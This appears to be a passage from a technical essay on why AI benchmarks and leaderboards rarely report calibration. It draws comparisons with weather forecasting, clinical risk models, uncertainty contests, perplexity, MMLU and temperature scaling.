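Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a product, to explain why leaderboard rankings differ from users' preferences. They acknowledge that a leaderboard is inanimate, but treat it as a consumer so that they can compare its utility with that of practitioners, the people who use language models in their work.

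In this framework, a leaderboard's utility depends only on a model's rank. A practitioner's utility depends on several qualities, such as accuracy, speed and energy use, and different practitioners can weigh them differently. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume only that improving one quality, with the rest unchanged, never makes a practitioner worse off. They identify three ways in which the two kinds of utility diverge:

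- An improvement in accuracy raises a leaderboard's utility only if the model overtakes a rival, but it always benefits a practitioner. If the best model scores 92%, the leaderboard gives researchers little reason to build a small, cheap one that scores 85%.
- Leaderboards treat predictions as free. A model can rank first even if it is too large or slow for most people to run.
- A model that copes better with unusual inputs, or treats groups of people more fairly, gains no places unless its score on the test data also rises.

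They do not discuss calibration among the neglected qualities, though they say their list is incomplete. Their argument easily extends to it, because better calibration helps users decide which answers to check but does not raise a model's rank on an accuracy leaderboard.

No single ranking would suit every practitioner, so instead of proposing a better ranking formula, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend that leaderboard hosts require authors to report figures such as model size and running time, which users can then weigh for themselves. Other researchers had suggested voluntary reporting, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think authors would have little reason to report these figures unless hosts required it.

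*Utility is in the Eye of the User* is an opinion paper, and its claim about what leaderboards reward follows largely from how it defines a leaderboard. How strongly researchers respond to that reward is a factual question, and some of the paper's examples suggest that they also respond to other things. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of its language understanding. Leaderboards did not reward its developers for making it smaller and faster. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky explain that people build such models because these improvements are useful in practice.

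### Why authors did not check calibration themselves

These incentives help explain why hosts did not add a calibration column and why authors did not publish figures that nobody requested. They explain less convincingly why authors did not check calibration privately. Authors could have done so even though the test labels were secret, because ImageNet released 50,000 labelled photographs for validation. The developers of the VGG networks ran most of their experiments on those photographs, so they had the correct labels and their networks' probabilities, which are all that a reliability diagram requires.

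Checking calibration privately would have taken little time, and some authors could have gained from it. A team whose network came second on accuracy but was better calibrated could have advertised that. Incentives do not easily explain why authors rarely did this. It would be less surprising if they did not know that calibration varied much between networks.

There is some evidence that researchers were unaware of the problem. Even Guo and colleagues, who were studying calibration, were surprised by the overconfidence they found in 2017. In 2020, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky described what leaderboards neglect but did not mention calibration. Neither case shows whether other researchers checked calibration privately, since unpublished checks would have left no record.

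Lack of awareness explains less after 2017, because a paper by Guo and colleagues that year had made the problem of poor calibration widely known. In 2020, Blagec and colleagues knew that the Brier score could reveal poor calibration, but most of the leaderboards they counted still used only one metric. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that OpenAI measured calibration for GPT-4, but they found no calibration result in the GPT-5.5 report.

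They attribute the continuing neglect of calibration to "convention, not difficulty". In machine translation, one of their examples, researchers can already estimate a translation's quality without a human translation to compare it with, and that estimate can serve as a measure of confidence. Papers still rarely report it beside BLEU, the usual score, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one.

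Low demand from users could explain the neglect of calibration as much as convention does. DistilBERT shows that developers will improve a quality that leaderboards don't measure, such as efficiency, when it is useful enough to the people who run the models. Those people notice almost immediately when a model is slow or expensive. They notice poor calibration only if they compare many recorded confidences with the outcomes, which they have no reason to do if they use only the model's answers. This may be why developers worked on efficiency while calibration remained mostly a specialist subject. But this is an inference from how models are used, since none of these papers reports a survey of users about calibration.

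Low demand may partly result from narrow reporting, because users are unlikely to ask for a figure they have never seen. Benchmark makers did respond when a related weakness became visible. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions released in 2018 after researchers found that existing systems could not reliably decline to answer unanswerable questions.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose adding a calibration column to leaderboards, and the likely effect depends on why calibration was neglected. If authors neglected it because leaderboards gave no credit for it, the column should lead them to report calibration and try to improve it. If users have little interest in calibration, authors may supply the figure when a leaderboard requires it but leave it out of their own papers.

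## Fields and contests that scored probabilities

Meteorologists were scoring forecasters on their probabilities sixty years before the first ImageNet contest. Medicine has had a guideline on reporting calibration since 2015, and a few machine-learning contests have ranked entrants on probabilities. Each case had something the main leaderboards lacked, such as users who act on the probabilities, a file format that collects them, or a rule about reporting. Comparing the cases gives a rough test of which of these matter.

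### Weather forecasting

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau described a dispute over grading forecasts that had already lasted more than half a century. Many scoring schemes let a forecaster improve his grade by "hedging", which meant publishing something other than what he expected. Brier wanted to prevent this, and remarked that it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to analyse the weather.

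Brier's remedy, now called the Brier score, gives forecasters no reason to hedge. It requires forecasts stated as probabilities, which meteorologists had discussed for decades. Brier's references include a 1920 paper on forecasting rain "in Percentages of Probability".

He illustrated the score with ten forecasts of the chance of rain. It rained three times, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on the original 0-to-2 scale. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would do best to say 30% every time, which would score 0.42. One who said "no rain" with certainty every time would score 0.60. Both would have the same accuracy, 70%, because a 30% chance of rain also counts as a forecast of "no rain".

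Brier also sorted 85 forecasts into five groups by their stated chance of rain and listed how often it rained in each, which amounts to a reliability diagram in table form. In every group, including forecasts of 80% or higher, it rained at most half the time. He advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

One section of the Weather Bureau tried the score for several months on experimental six-hour forecasts. Brier attributed most of the early criticism to misunderstanding, or to disappointment at how rarely anyone could predict rain with much confidence.

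Both methods are now part of forecasters' ordinary training. Wilson's *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, an Environment Canada course for forecasters, teaches the Brier score and the reliability diagram together. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy's 1993 warning that ignoring uncertainty "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

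Weather forecasting lends itself to this kind of checking. When a forecaster publishes "70% chance of rain", the probability is the forecast, so there is no separate answer to mark right or wrong. The outcome is known within hours, and forecasters make new forecasts every day, so they soon have enough 70% forecasts to count how often it rained. An image classifier also produces a probability, but its developers usually publish the label, which an evaluator can grade without the probability.

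Still, these conditions did not produce good scoring by themselves. Weather had the same quick outcomes during the half-century of disputes that Brier described.

### Clinical prediction models

Doctors also act on probabilities. A common rule for preventing heart disease is to treat people whose risk over the next ten years exceeds 20%, so a model that overstates risk leads to unnecessary treatment.

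*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a study of two million British patients. The NICE Framingham model separated high-risk from low-risk patients slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. At the 20% risk threshold, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011. A leaderboard sorted by AUROC would have ranked NICE Framingham first, even though using it would lead to overtreatment.

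Most medical researchers studying machine learning did not report calibration, even though people who use medical predictions act on the probabilities. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) examined 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. They found the studies through a search covering January 2016 to August 2017. In 56 of the studies (79%), the researchers did not address calibration. Van Calster and colleagues cite this review and four others as evidence that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination.

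Later reviews vary by disease and type of model. *Prediction model for cognitive frailty in older adults* (2023) covered eight models and found discrimination figures for seven and calibration results for five. *Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults* (2026) reviewed 32 models for people with diabetes and found discrimination figures for all of them. Twenty of its studies checked calibration in some way and four did not.

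Some of those checks were weak. In the 2023 review, four of the five calibration results came from the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups patients by predicted risk and tests whether the number of cases in each group fits the prediction. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the test because its P value does not show how large the miscalibration is or whether the model overstates or understates risk.

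Two other reviews from 2026 found less reporting of calibration. *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches*, on coronary artery disease, omitted a calibration analysis because most studies lacked calibration figures or used unsuitable methods. *Risk prediction model for parastomal hernia after colorectal cancer surgery* found that most studies did not assess or report calibration adequately.

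Heart surgery is a more useful contrast because it has both established risk scores and newer machine-learning models. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), the maintainers of the STS models, an established set of scores, re-estimate them periodically. Researchers have published many recalibrations of EuroSCORE II, another established score, as its predictions drifted from actual death rates. For machine-learning models across medicine, the same review describes calibration as the performance measure that researchers most often leave out.

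This suggests that actual users matter more than potential ones. If surgeons already rely on a score, they may notice that it predicts too many deaths. A newly published model may have no users to notice such an error, even if its authors intend it for the clinic. But a single review of one specialty is weak evidence for this explanation, and the established scores also have organizations that maintain them.

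### Reporting guidelines in medicine

TRIPOD, a 2015 guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, recommends reporting calibration. Christodoulou and colleagues, whose search began in 2016, still found studies that omitted it, though some of the researchers may have finished their work before they could have followed the guideline.

TRIPOD+AI, released in 2024, updated the guideline to cover machine learning. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* (2026) describes calibration reporting as a requirement of the new version and reports calibration for its main model. That model discriminated very well but remained imperfectly calibrated even after correction, and its highest predicted risks were too extreme.

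It is unclear whether either guideline improved reporting overall. Calibration was addressed in 21% of the studies that Christodoulou and colleagues examined and in a majority of those in the two frailty reviews. However, most of the frailty models used logistic regression, and Christodoulou and colleagues looked only at comparisons involving machine learning, so the difference could come from the type of research. The coronary and hernia reviews also show little sign of general improvement by 2026. A fair test would compare similar studies from before and after each guideline.

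### The uncertainty challenge of 2004 and 2005

Some machine-learning researchers tried to bring probabilities into competitions long before Guo and colleagues studied deep networks. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006) describes a contest that tested whether algorithms could make good probabilistic predictions. Twenty groups entered before the December 2004 deadline. The contest had two classification tasks and three regression tasks, in which the answer is a quantity rather than a category.

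The organizers scored entries on both their single best predictions and their probabilities. For regression, the first score was mean squared error, the average squared distance between the predicted and true values. The second was negative log predictive density, a version of log loss for numerical quantities that penalizes an entry for giving little probability to values near the truth.

*A Pragmatic Bayesian Approach to Predictive Uncertainty* (Murray and Snelson, 2006) describes an entry that scored best on the probabilistic score and worst on squared error. The task was to estimate the depth of a light on a robot arm from its position in two camera images. The training data fell into ten clusters, each at a different depth, so Murray and Snelson trained a separate network for each cluster and assigned some probability to all ten.

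Suppose such a model assigns a 90% chance to a depth near 220 and a 10% chance to one near 150. Its probabilistic score won't be very bad in either case, because it assigned some probability to both. But squared error is calculated from the average of its predictions, 213, which is close to neither depth. Murray and Snelson thought they would probably have done much better on squared error by committing to one cluster each time, at the risk of a very bad probabilistic score whenever they chose the wrong one.

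Murray and Snelson point out that both scores reward honest reporting in theory. But an organizer who wanted one ranking would have had to choose between them, and this entry would have placed first under one and last under the other. Another team objected to the probabilistic score because it doesn't account for how far a wrong prediction lies from the truth. This disagreement over how to score probabilities may have made accuracy look like the safer option for other benchmarks.

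Low interest at the start does not explain why the uncertainty challenge had so little influence. The Southampton workshop that hosted it in April 2005 also hosted the Visual Object Classes Challenge, a contest in recognizing objects in photographs. Only twelve teams entered the object contest, but it continued every year until 2012 and became a model for ImageNet. The uncertainty challenge did not grow into a comparable series, and the *Machine Learning Challenges Workshop (MLCW)* page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists no later edition of the workshop.

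### Speech recognition and log-loss contests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a different approach in its evaluations of speech recognition, where confidence was a supplementary measure. A system could attach to each word in its transcript a probability that the word was right. NIST's measure, normalized cross entropy, compares the log loss of these probabilities with the loss from giving every word the same confidence, equal to the overall share of words that were right:

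normalized cross entropy = (constant loss − system's loss) / constant loss

A system scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if its confidence is no more informative than the constant. Overconfidence can make the score negative. The first section described three models that were each right 80% of the time. The one that always reported 80% confidence would score 0, the one that always reported 99% would score −0.86, and the one that reported 96% or 64% would score 0.18.

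The main measure in speech recognition remained the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words. This is understandable if people mainly read the transcripts. A confidence value helps someone decide which words to check, but a reader of the finished text may never see it.

Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, has ranked entrants by log loss in many of them, including the early editions of its annual contest on US college basketball. Sportmonks, a sports-data company, describes another Kaggle contest in which entrants predicted the probabilities of more than 150,000 football results from each team's previous ten matches. The organizers converted bookmakers' odds into probabilities as a benchmark. Probabilities are clearly useful in betting, since a bettor needs to know whether a team's chance of winning is higher than the odds imply.

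Kaggle's example probably had little effect on research leaderboards because each contest has its own data and scoring rule. Entrants therefore do not need comparable figures from earlier papers, whereas researchers usually do. Even a contest ranked by log loss does not show which entrants are well calibrated, because log loss also rewards discrimination.

### Recent contests and what their files contain

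Later organizers still had trouble turning uncertainty into a ranking. *Introducing the Shifts Challenge* (2021), from the Oxford machine-learning group OATML, called the choice of metric the major difficulty in designing the contest. The group wanted a single number for both accuracy on unfamiliar data and the quality of a model's uncertainty. It chose retention curves, which show how a model's error changes as it keeps more of its predictions, starting with the most confident. These curves depend on the order of the confidences, so a model could score well while overstating all of them.

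Teams in the Technical University of Denmark's *Predictive Uncertainty Challenge 2026*, a summer-school contest held in August, identified 57 classes of wildlife in photographs from automatic cameras, some of them at locations absent from the training data. The organizers ranked the teams separately on ECE, log loss, the Brier score and AUROC, converted each rank into points, and added the points. They displayed accuracy but did not count it toward the score.

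In an invented leaderboard of three teams in the organizers' slides, first place on a metric earns two points, second place earns one and last place earns none.

| Team | ECE | Log loss | Brier score | AUROC | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.031 | 1.12 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 6 |
| B | 0.024 | 1.18 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 4 |
| A | 0.161 | 1.66 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 2 |

Team A is best at separating its right answers from its wrong ones but finishes last because it does worst on everything else. A leaderboard can therefore give credit for calibration and still produce a single ranking, though this contest was for students, and researchers elsewhere might not accept such a ranking.

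Each line of a team's file holds a probability for every class, so the organizers can compute both accuracy and calibration. Files like this would have been a burden for ImageNet. After its first year the contest had 100,000 test images and 1,000 categories, so each entry would have held 100 million numbers. But file size was no obstacle to measuring the calibration of a system's first choice, because that takes only one probability per image, or 100,000 numbers in all.

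A leaderboard probably has to collect probabilities to report calibration, but the speech-recognition case suggests that collecting them is not enough to make calibration a headline result. A required format is harder to ignore than a reporting guideline. The Technical University of Denmark requires the probabilities on each line to add up to about 1, so a team cannot enter with labels alone, whereas a medical researcher can leave calibration out of a paper unless an editor or reviewer objects.

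## Perplexity and the move to accuracy-scored language tasks

Language-model researchers once routinely scored their models on probabilities. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers ran the model over new text, recorded the probability it gave to each token that actually occurred, and reported the result as perplexity. Around 2020 their papers began to report mostly accuracy, on tasks such as answering exam questions. Miscalibration worsens perplexity but doesn't change accuracy, so this shift removed a penalty for poor calibration.

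### How perplexity penalizes miscalibration

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average log loss per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ )

where T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t after reading the text before it. If the model gave that token 50%, it pays 0.7 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it gave 1%, it pays 4.6 nats. A model that always divides its probability evenly among 20 tokens, one of which occurs, has a perplexity of 20. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, treat perplexity as an upper limit on the average number of plausible next words. For the best models of the time, it was between 10 and 30.

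Suppose that "the" follows a certain phrase 80% of the time and "a" follows it the other 20%. A model that assigns them probabilities of 80% and 20% has a perplexity of 1.65. A model that assigns them 99% and 1% has a perplexity of 2.53, although it also ranks "the" first.

The split of log loss into calibration error and refinement error, which Berta and colleagues applied to image classifiers, also works for language models. Take all the places in a text where the model gave the same list of probabilities, and write qⱼ for the probability of token j and rⱼ for how often token j actually came next. The average loss in those places is

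−Σⱼ rⱼ ln qⱼ = Σⱼ rⱼ ln(rⱼ / qⱼ) − Σⱼ rⱼ ln rⱼ

The first sum on the right is the calibration error, which is zero if the probabilities match the frequencies and positive if they don't. The remaining term is the refinement error, which is small when the model can identify places where one token nearly always follows. For the model that assigns 99%, the calibration error is 0.43 nats and the refinement error is 0.50 nats.

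A low perplexity limits miscalibration because the calibration error cannot exceed the total loss, but the limit is loose. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to its top token in places where that token occurs half the time, and divides the rest among the other tokens in the right proportions. This overconfidence adds only 0.02 nats to its loss, enough to raise a perplexity of 20 to 20.4.

Other improvements can easily hide a difference that small. Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that doubling the size of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 from 762 million to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) cut perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles by 21%. A larger model could be overconfident by 10 percentage points and still beat a smaller, well-calibrated one.

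Training a model on log loss doesn't guarantee good calibration either. *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) found that the models' confidence kept rising during training, whether their predictions were right or wrong.

### Why calibrated tokens do not ensure calibrated answers

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, but users care about whole answers. A model with high confidence that Canberra is Australia's capital may still divide its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so the probability of either wording understates its confidence in the fact. Text also contains errors, so if half the pages on a subject repeat a myth, a model that predicts those pages with perfect calibration will repeat it half the time.

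Small errors in predicting tokens can also add up over a long passage. Braverman and colleagues had four models generate text and measured the uncertainty of each model's next-word predictions during generation. If a model imitated the language well, this uncertainty would match its perplexity on real text. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on real text but 61.2 on text it had generated. The smallest increase among the four models was from 28.1 to 34.7.

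A language model with a low loss can still generate text that turns into gibberish. In an extreme case, a model writes 1,000-word documents perfectly, except that at each word it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to random words for the rest of the document. This flaw adds only about 0.001 nats per word to its loss on real text, but about 63% of the documents it writes will turn into gibberish before the end.

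Braverman and colleagues use "calibration" to mean the match between a model's uncertainty on real text and its uncertainty on text it generates. They did not test whether confident answers were more often correct, so the drift in GPT-2's text does not measure overconfidence in its answers.

Radford and colleagues did score answers directly, using the factual questions in Natural Questions. GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of them correctly, but on the 1% where it was most confident, it got 63.1% right. The researchers call its answer probabilities "well calibrated" and list its thirty most confident answers. Twenty-two of these (73%) are correct, and their mean probability is 59%. GPT-2 was somewhat underconfident on these answers, though with only thirty, the difference could be chance.

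### What the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers reported

OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, in 2020. The table counts each column of scores in the two papers' results tables as one result. The GPT-3 count covers the tables for established datasets in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

| Type of score | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity or another form of log loss | 7 | 2 |
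| Accuracy | 3 | 22 |
| Other, such as translation and summary scores | 4 | 14 |

GPT-2's developers mainly claimed that it set a record on seven of eight language-modelling datasets. Two of its log-loss results are reported in bits per byte or per character, which are log losses with a different unit of text and base of logarithm. A summary chart near the beginning of the GPT-3 paper averages results on 42 benchmarks, all scored by accuracy.

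Part of the change came from overlap between training and test data. Brown and colleagues dropped four datasets drawn from Wikipedia because GPT-3's training data contained all of their text, and a fifth because the training data contained much of it. They kept two perplexity results, for the Penn Treebank, a collection that predates the modern internet, and LAMBADA, a set of passages with the last word missing. Even with all five dropped datasets included, accuracy results would have outnumbered log-loss results by 22 to 7.

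A larger cause was that Brown and colleagues wanted to show that GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples placed in its prompt. They could not test this on the Penn Treebank, because it is continuous text with no separate examples to put in the prompt. They still plotted log loss to show how training improved with computing power, and argued that lowering this loss improved performance on many tasks.

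Reporting of LAMBADA results changed in a similar way. *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) compared models mainly by perplexity and by how highly they ranked the missing word, because their accuracy was close to zero. Its best model had a "respectable" perplexity of 768 but could almost never guess the word. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers reported both perplexity and accuracy for LAMBADA. *GLM* (2021) used accuracy for LAMBADA and perplexity for a separate text collection.

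Some papers still reported perplexity. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large collection of training text, included perplexities that its researchers had computed for four versions of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, listed Gopher's perplexities on two datasets in an appendix, next to its accuracy on LAMBADA.

### How a multiple-choice test uses probabilities and then discards them

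Most accuracy scores for GPT-3 on multiple-choice tests still depended on probabilities. One example is the MMLU benchmark, which covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 four-option questions in prompts ending with "Answer:". They compared its probabilities for the tokens A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as its answer.

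One of their sample questions asks how many numbers there are in the list from 25 to 100. Suppose a model gives these probabilities, with the remaining 20% on tokens other than the four letters:

| Option | Probability | Share among the four options |
|---|---|---|
| A: 75 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| B: 76 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C: 22 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| D: 23 | 0.02 | 0.025 |

Suppose a model gives answer B a probability of 50%, the highest of the options, and B is correct. The harness, the software that runs the test, picks B and records one correct answer. It would record the same result if the probability were 97%. To measure calibration as well, the evaluator only needs to save the probability of the chosen answer, which is one extra number for each of MMLU's 14,079 test questions.

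Brown and colleagues compared the likelihood of each complete answer, the product of its tokens' probabilities, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage. They usually corrected for this by comparing the likelihood per token. A two-token answer with each token at 50% has a total likelihood of 25%, so it loses to a one-token answer at 40%, but it wins on the average per token.

For three datasets, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" instead divided each answer's likelihood by its likelihood after a generic prompt such as "Answer:", because this improved results on the development data. The division offsets the advantage of phrases that are common in any context. The adjusted scores don't add up to 1, so an evaluator would have to convert them into probabilities, and the choice of conversion could affect the measured calibration. MMLU avoids most of this difficulty because its answers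 are scored as single letters.

Some models did not give probabilities for the options. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, which writes out its answer as text, and counted the option that shared the most tokens with that text as the model's choice. Measuring its confidence would have required extra work.

### What MMLU found about GPT-3's calibration

Hendrycks and colleagues did use GPT-3's probabilities to measure its calibration. They wrote that people should not trust a model's prediction "unless the model is calibrated". For each of the 57 subjects, they compared GPT-3's average confidence with its accuracy, both with no sample questions in the prompt and with a few.

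| | No sample questions | A few sample questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 37.7% | 43.9% |
| Largest gap between confidence and accuracy in a subject | 24 points | 14 points |
| Correlation between confidence and accuracy across subjects | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Without sample questions, GPT-3's RMS calibration error in elementary mathematics was 19.4%. Even with samples, it made some very confident mistakes. Asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, it answered 23 with 97.5% confidence, but the correct answer is 46 (23 pairs).

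These gaps could understate the problem because overconfidence and underconfidence within a subject cancel out in its average. But chance tends to inflate the largest gap. Some subjects have only about 100 questions, so their measured accuracy can easily be off by 5 points, and the most extreme of the 57 subjects could be off by more than 10. The 24-point gap is probably too large for chance to explain, but this is less certain for the 14-point gap.

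The MMLU paper covered calibration in one paragraph and two graphs, one of which was in an appendix. Its main results table listed accuracy, and Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU as a test of a model's "multitask accuracy". A developer who followed their official scoring would therefore report only accuracy, even if the harness also obtained the model's answer probabilities.

Later users of MMLU mostly reported accuracy without calibration. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, describes earlier language-model benchmarks as collections of datasets, each with one standard metric, "usually accuracy". The nine developers' reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed contain no calibration figure for MMLU or any other benchmark. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, however, did measure calibration on MMLU.

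### Why perplexities became hard to compare

Developers had good reasons to stop using perplexity to compare models. One was that models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a 100-word passage exactly the same probability, for a total loss of 390 nats. The first model's tokeniser splits the passage into 130 tokens, so its loss is 3.0 nats per token and its perplexity is 20. The second's splits it into 150 tokens, so its loss is 2.6 nats per token and its perplexity is 13.5. The second model looks much better, although both predicted the passage equally well.

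Radford and colleagues solved this by dividing the total loss by a fixed unit, such as the number of words or bytes. But the older datasets had other quirks that seldom appeared in GPT-2's training data, such as detached punctuation and a placeholder for rare words. Removing as many of these as possible improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. For comparison, GPT-2 beat the previous record on one Wikipedia dataset by less than one point, 17.5 against 18.3.

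Perplexity also depends on how much preceding text the model sees. A model can read only a limited stretch at once, and giving every token a full stretch of preceding text is slow. *GLM* moved the stretch forward 256 tokens at a time and scored only the last 256 tokens in each. A different step would give some tokens more or less context and could change the perplexity.

Perplexity was also hard to compare between people and models. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) criticizes a presentation that compared a human perplexity of about 12 with GPT-3's 20.5. The two figures came from different datasets, and the method used to estimate human perplexity was, according to the paper, an even bigger problem.

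Post-training could make perplexity on web pages a poor measure of the quality developers wanted. A question on a web page might be followed by another question or an advertisement, but developers train a chatbot to answer it. This training could lower the probability the model gives to ordinary web text, so its perplexity might get worse while its answers improve.

An early example of changing priorities is T0, a model trained on many tasks written as instructions. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) left LAMBADA out of T0's evaluation, partly because LAMBADA required predicting an open-ended next word, while the other completion tasks offered a few choices. The extra training had not made T0 worse at LAMBADA, and on one version it scored 40.5%, compared with 10.7% for a model without that training.

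These problems are much smaller for multiple-choice tests. Every model divides its probability among the same four letters, however its tokeniser splits text, and developers train chatbots to answer questions. An evaluator could therefore have reported the log loss of the correct letter alongside accuracy on MMLU. A model that gave every option 25% would score 1.39 nats, and an overconfident model could score worse even if it got more than a quarter of the questions right.

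## The argument that temperature scaling makes calibration not worth benchmarking

A developer who knows that a model is overconfident may still see no reason to put calibration on a leaderboard, because a cheap repair exists. The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer can remove most miscalibration after training by fitting one number, the temperature.
2. The repair does not change the model's answers, so accuracy stays the same.
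3. A benchmark should rank models on what is hard to fix.
4. Benchmarks therefore need not rank models on calibration.

Guo and colleagues supplied the main evidence that temperature scaling works, in the same paper that made overconfidence widely known. Berta and colleagues come closest to arguing that calibration is therefore not worth benchmarking. They recommend choosing the version of a network with the lowest refinement error, which measures how well it separates the categories, and ignoring calibration error at that stage because a developer can remove it later. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) reaches a similar result in a theoretical setting. Choosing the strength of regularization by classification error and then applying temperature scaling gave the lowest test error and very good calibration.

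Both papers give advice on training a model, and extending that advice to leaderboards requires the third step above. The papers show that researchers considered calibration fixable, but not that benchmark designers left it out for that reason.

### Fitting the temperature

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, then leave its weights alone.
2. Run it on labelled examples that it did not train on, and save the raw scores for every option.
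3. Find the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on those examples.
4. From then on, divide all raw scores by T before turning them into probabilities.

Guo and colleagues fitted T on 5,000 labelled images for the CIFAR datasets and 25,000 for ImageNet. These can be the same images that a developer already uses to choose training settings. The fitting takes about ten iterations, or a fraction of a second.

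It is quick because the log loss has a single lowest point when written in terms of 1/T. At that point,

average of z_y = average of Σⱼ qⱼ zⱼ

where z_y is the raw score of the right option, zⱼ the raw score of option j, and qⱼ its probability after the correction. In an overconfident network the right-hand side is too large, because too much probability sits on the highest score. Raising T spreads the probability out until the two sides match.

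The overconfident network from the earlier example gives its three options scores of 6, 3 and 0 on every image. Its confidence is 95%, but the top option is right on only 73% of test images, and the second is right on the rest. The average score of the right option is 0.73 × 6 + 0.27 × 3 = 5.19, and a temperature of 2.08 satisfies the equation. This lowers confidence to 77% and log loss from 0.86 to 0.65. The remaining 4 points of overconfidence persist because a single temperature cannot correct all three probabilities at once.

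The table gives some of the results that Guo and colleagues obtained.

| Network and data | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| DenseNet (40 layers), CIFAR-100 | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| ResNet (110 layers), CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet (161 layers), ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| Text classifier, newsgroup posts | 0.080 | 0.041 |
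| Text classifier, Reuters news | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Temperature scaling lowered ECE in 18 of the 19 pairings of network and dataset tested, and it left test error unchanged in all 19. The exception was Reuters, where the network was already well calibrated. More complicated methods often did worse. Histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the success rate observed in its bin, raised the DenseNet's error on ImageNet from 23% to 48%.

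Temperature scaling also works on a newer design. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, applied it to a popular Vision Transformer. ECE on ImageNet fell from 0.094 to 0.026, and accuracy stayed at 85.14%. ACE, another binned measure, fell only from 0.094 to 0.055, so how well temperature scaling appears to work depends on the metric.

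### What Kadavath and colleagues found in language models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) extended the evidence to language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They worked at the AI company Anthropic and tested four of its models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used models trained only to predict text.

The researchers began with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, BIG-bench (a large collection of tasks contributed by many researchers) and three other tests. When the prompt listed the options by letter, the largest models were well calibrated. Calibration generally improved with model size and with a few sample questions in the prompt. It was worse when the model had to write out an option in full, and worse again when "none of the above" replaced the last option, which even the largest model chose too rarely. Across the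 BIG-bench tasks, the researchers found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration, so accuracy on one of these tasks is a poor guide to calibration on it.

They then tested the model on questions without answer options. After the model wrote an answer, they asked it in a second prompt whether that answer was true or false, and took the probability of "true" as its confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, but with twenty examples it was reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the question also helped, mainly where answers were short. Answers the largest model rated above 50% were correct much more often than its answers overall.

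In a third set of experiments, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They generated 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training target. The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions worked after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks listed. Neither version was trained on the school maths problems.

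| Test questions | AUROC: trivia only | AUROC: four tasks | Brier score: trivia only | Brier score: four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
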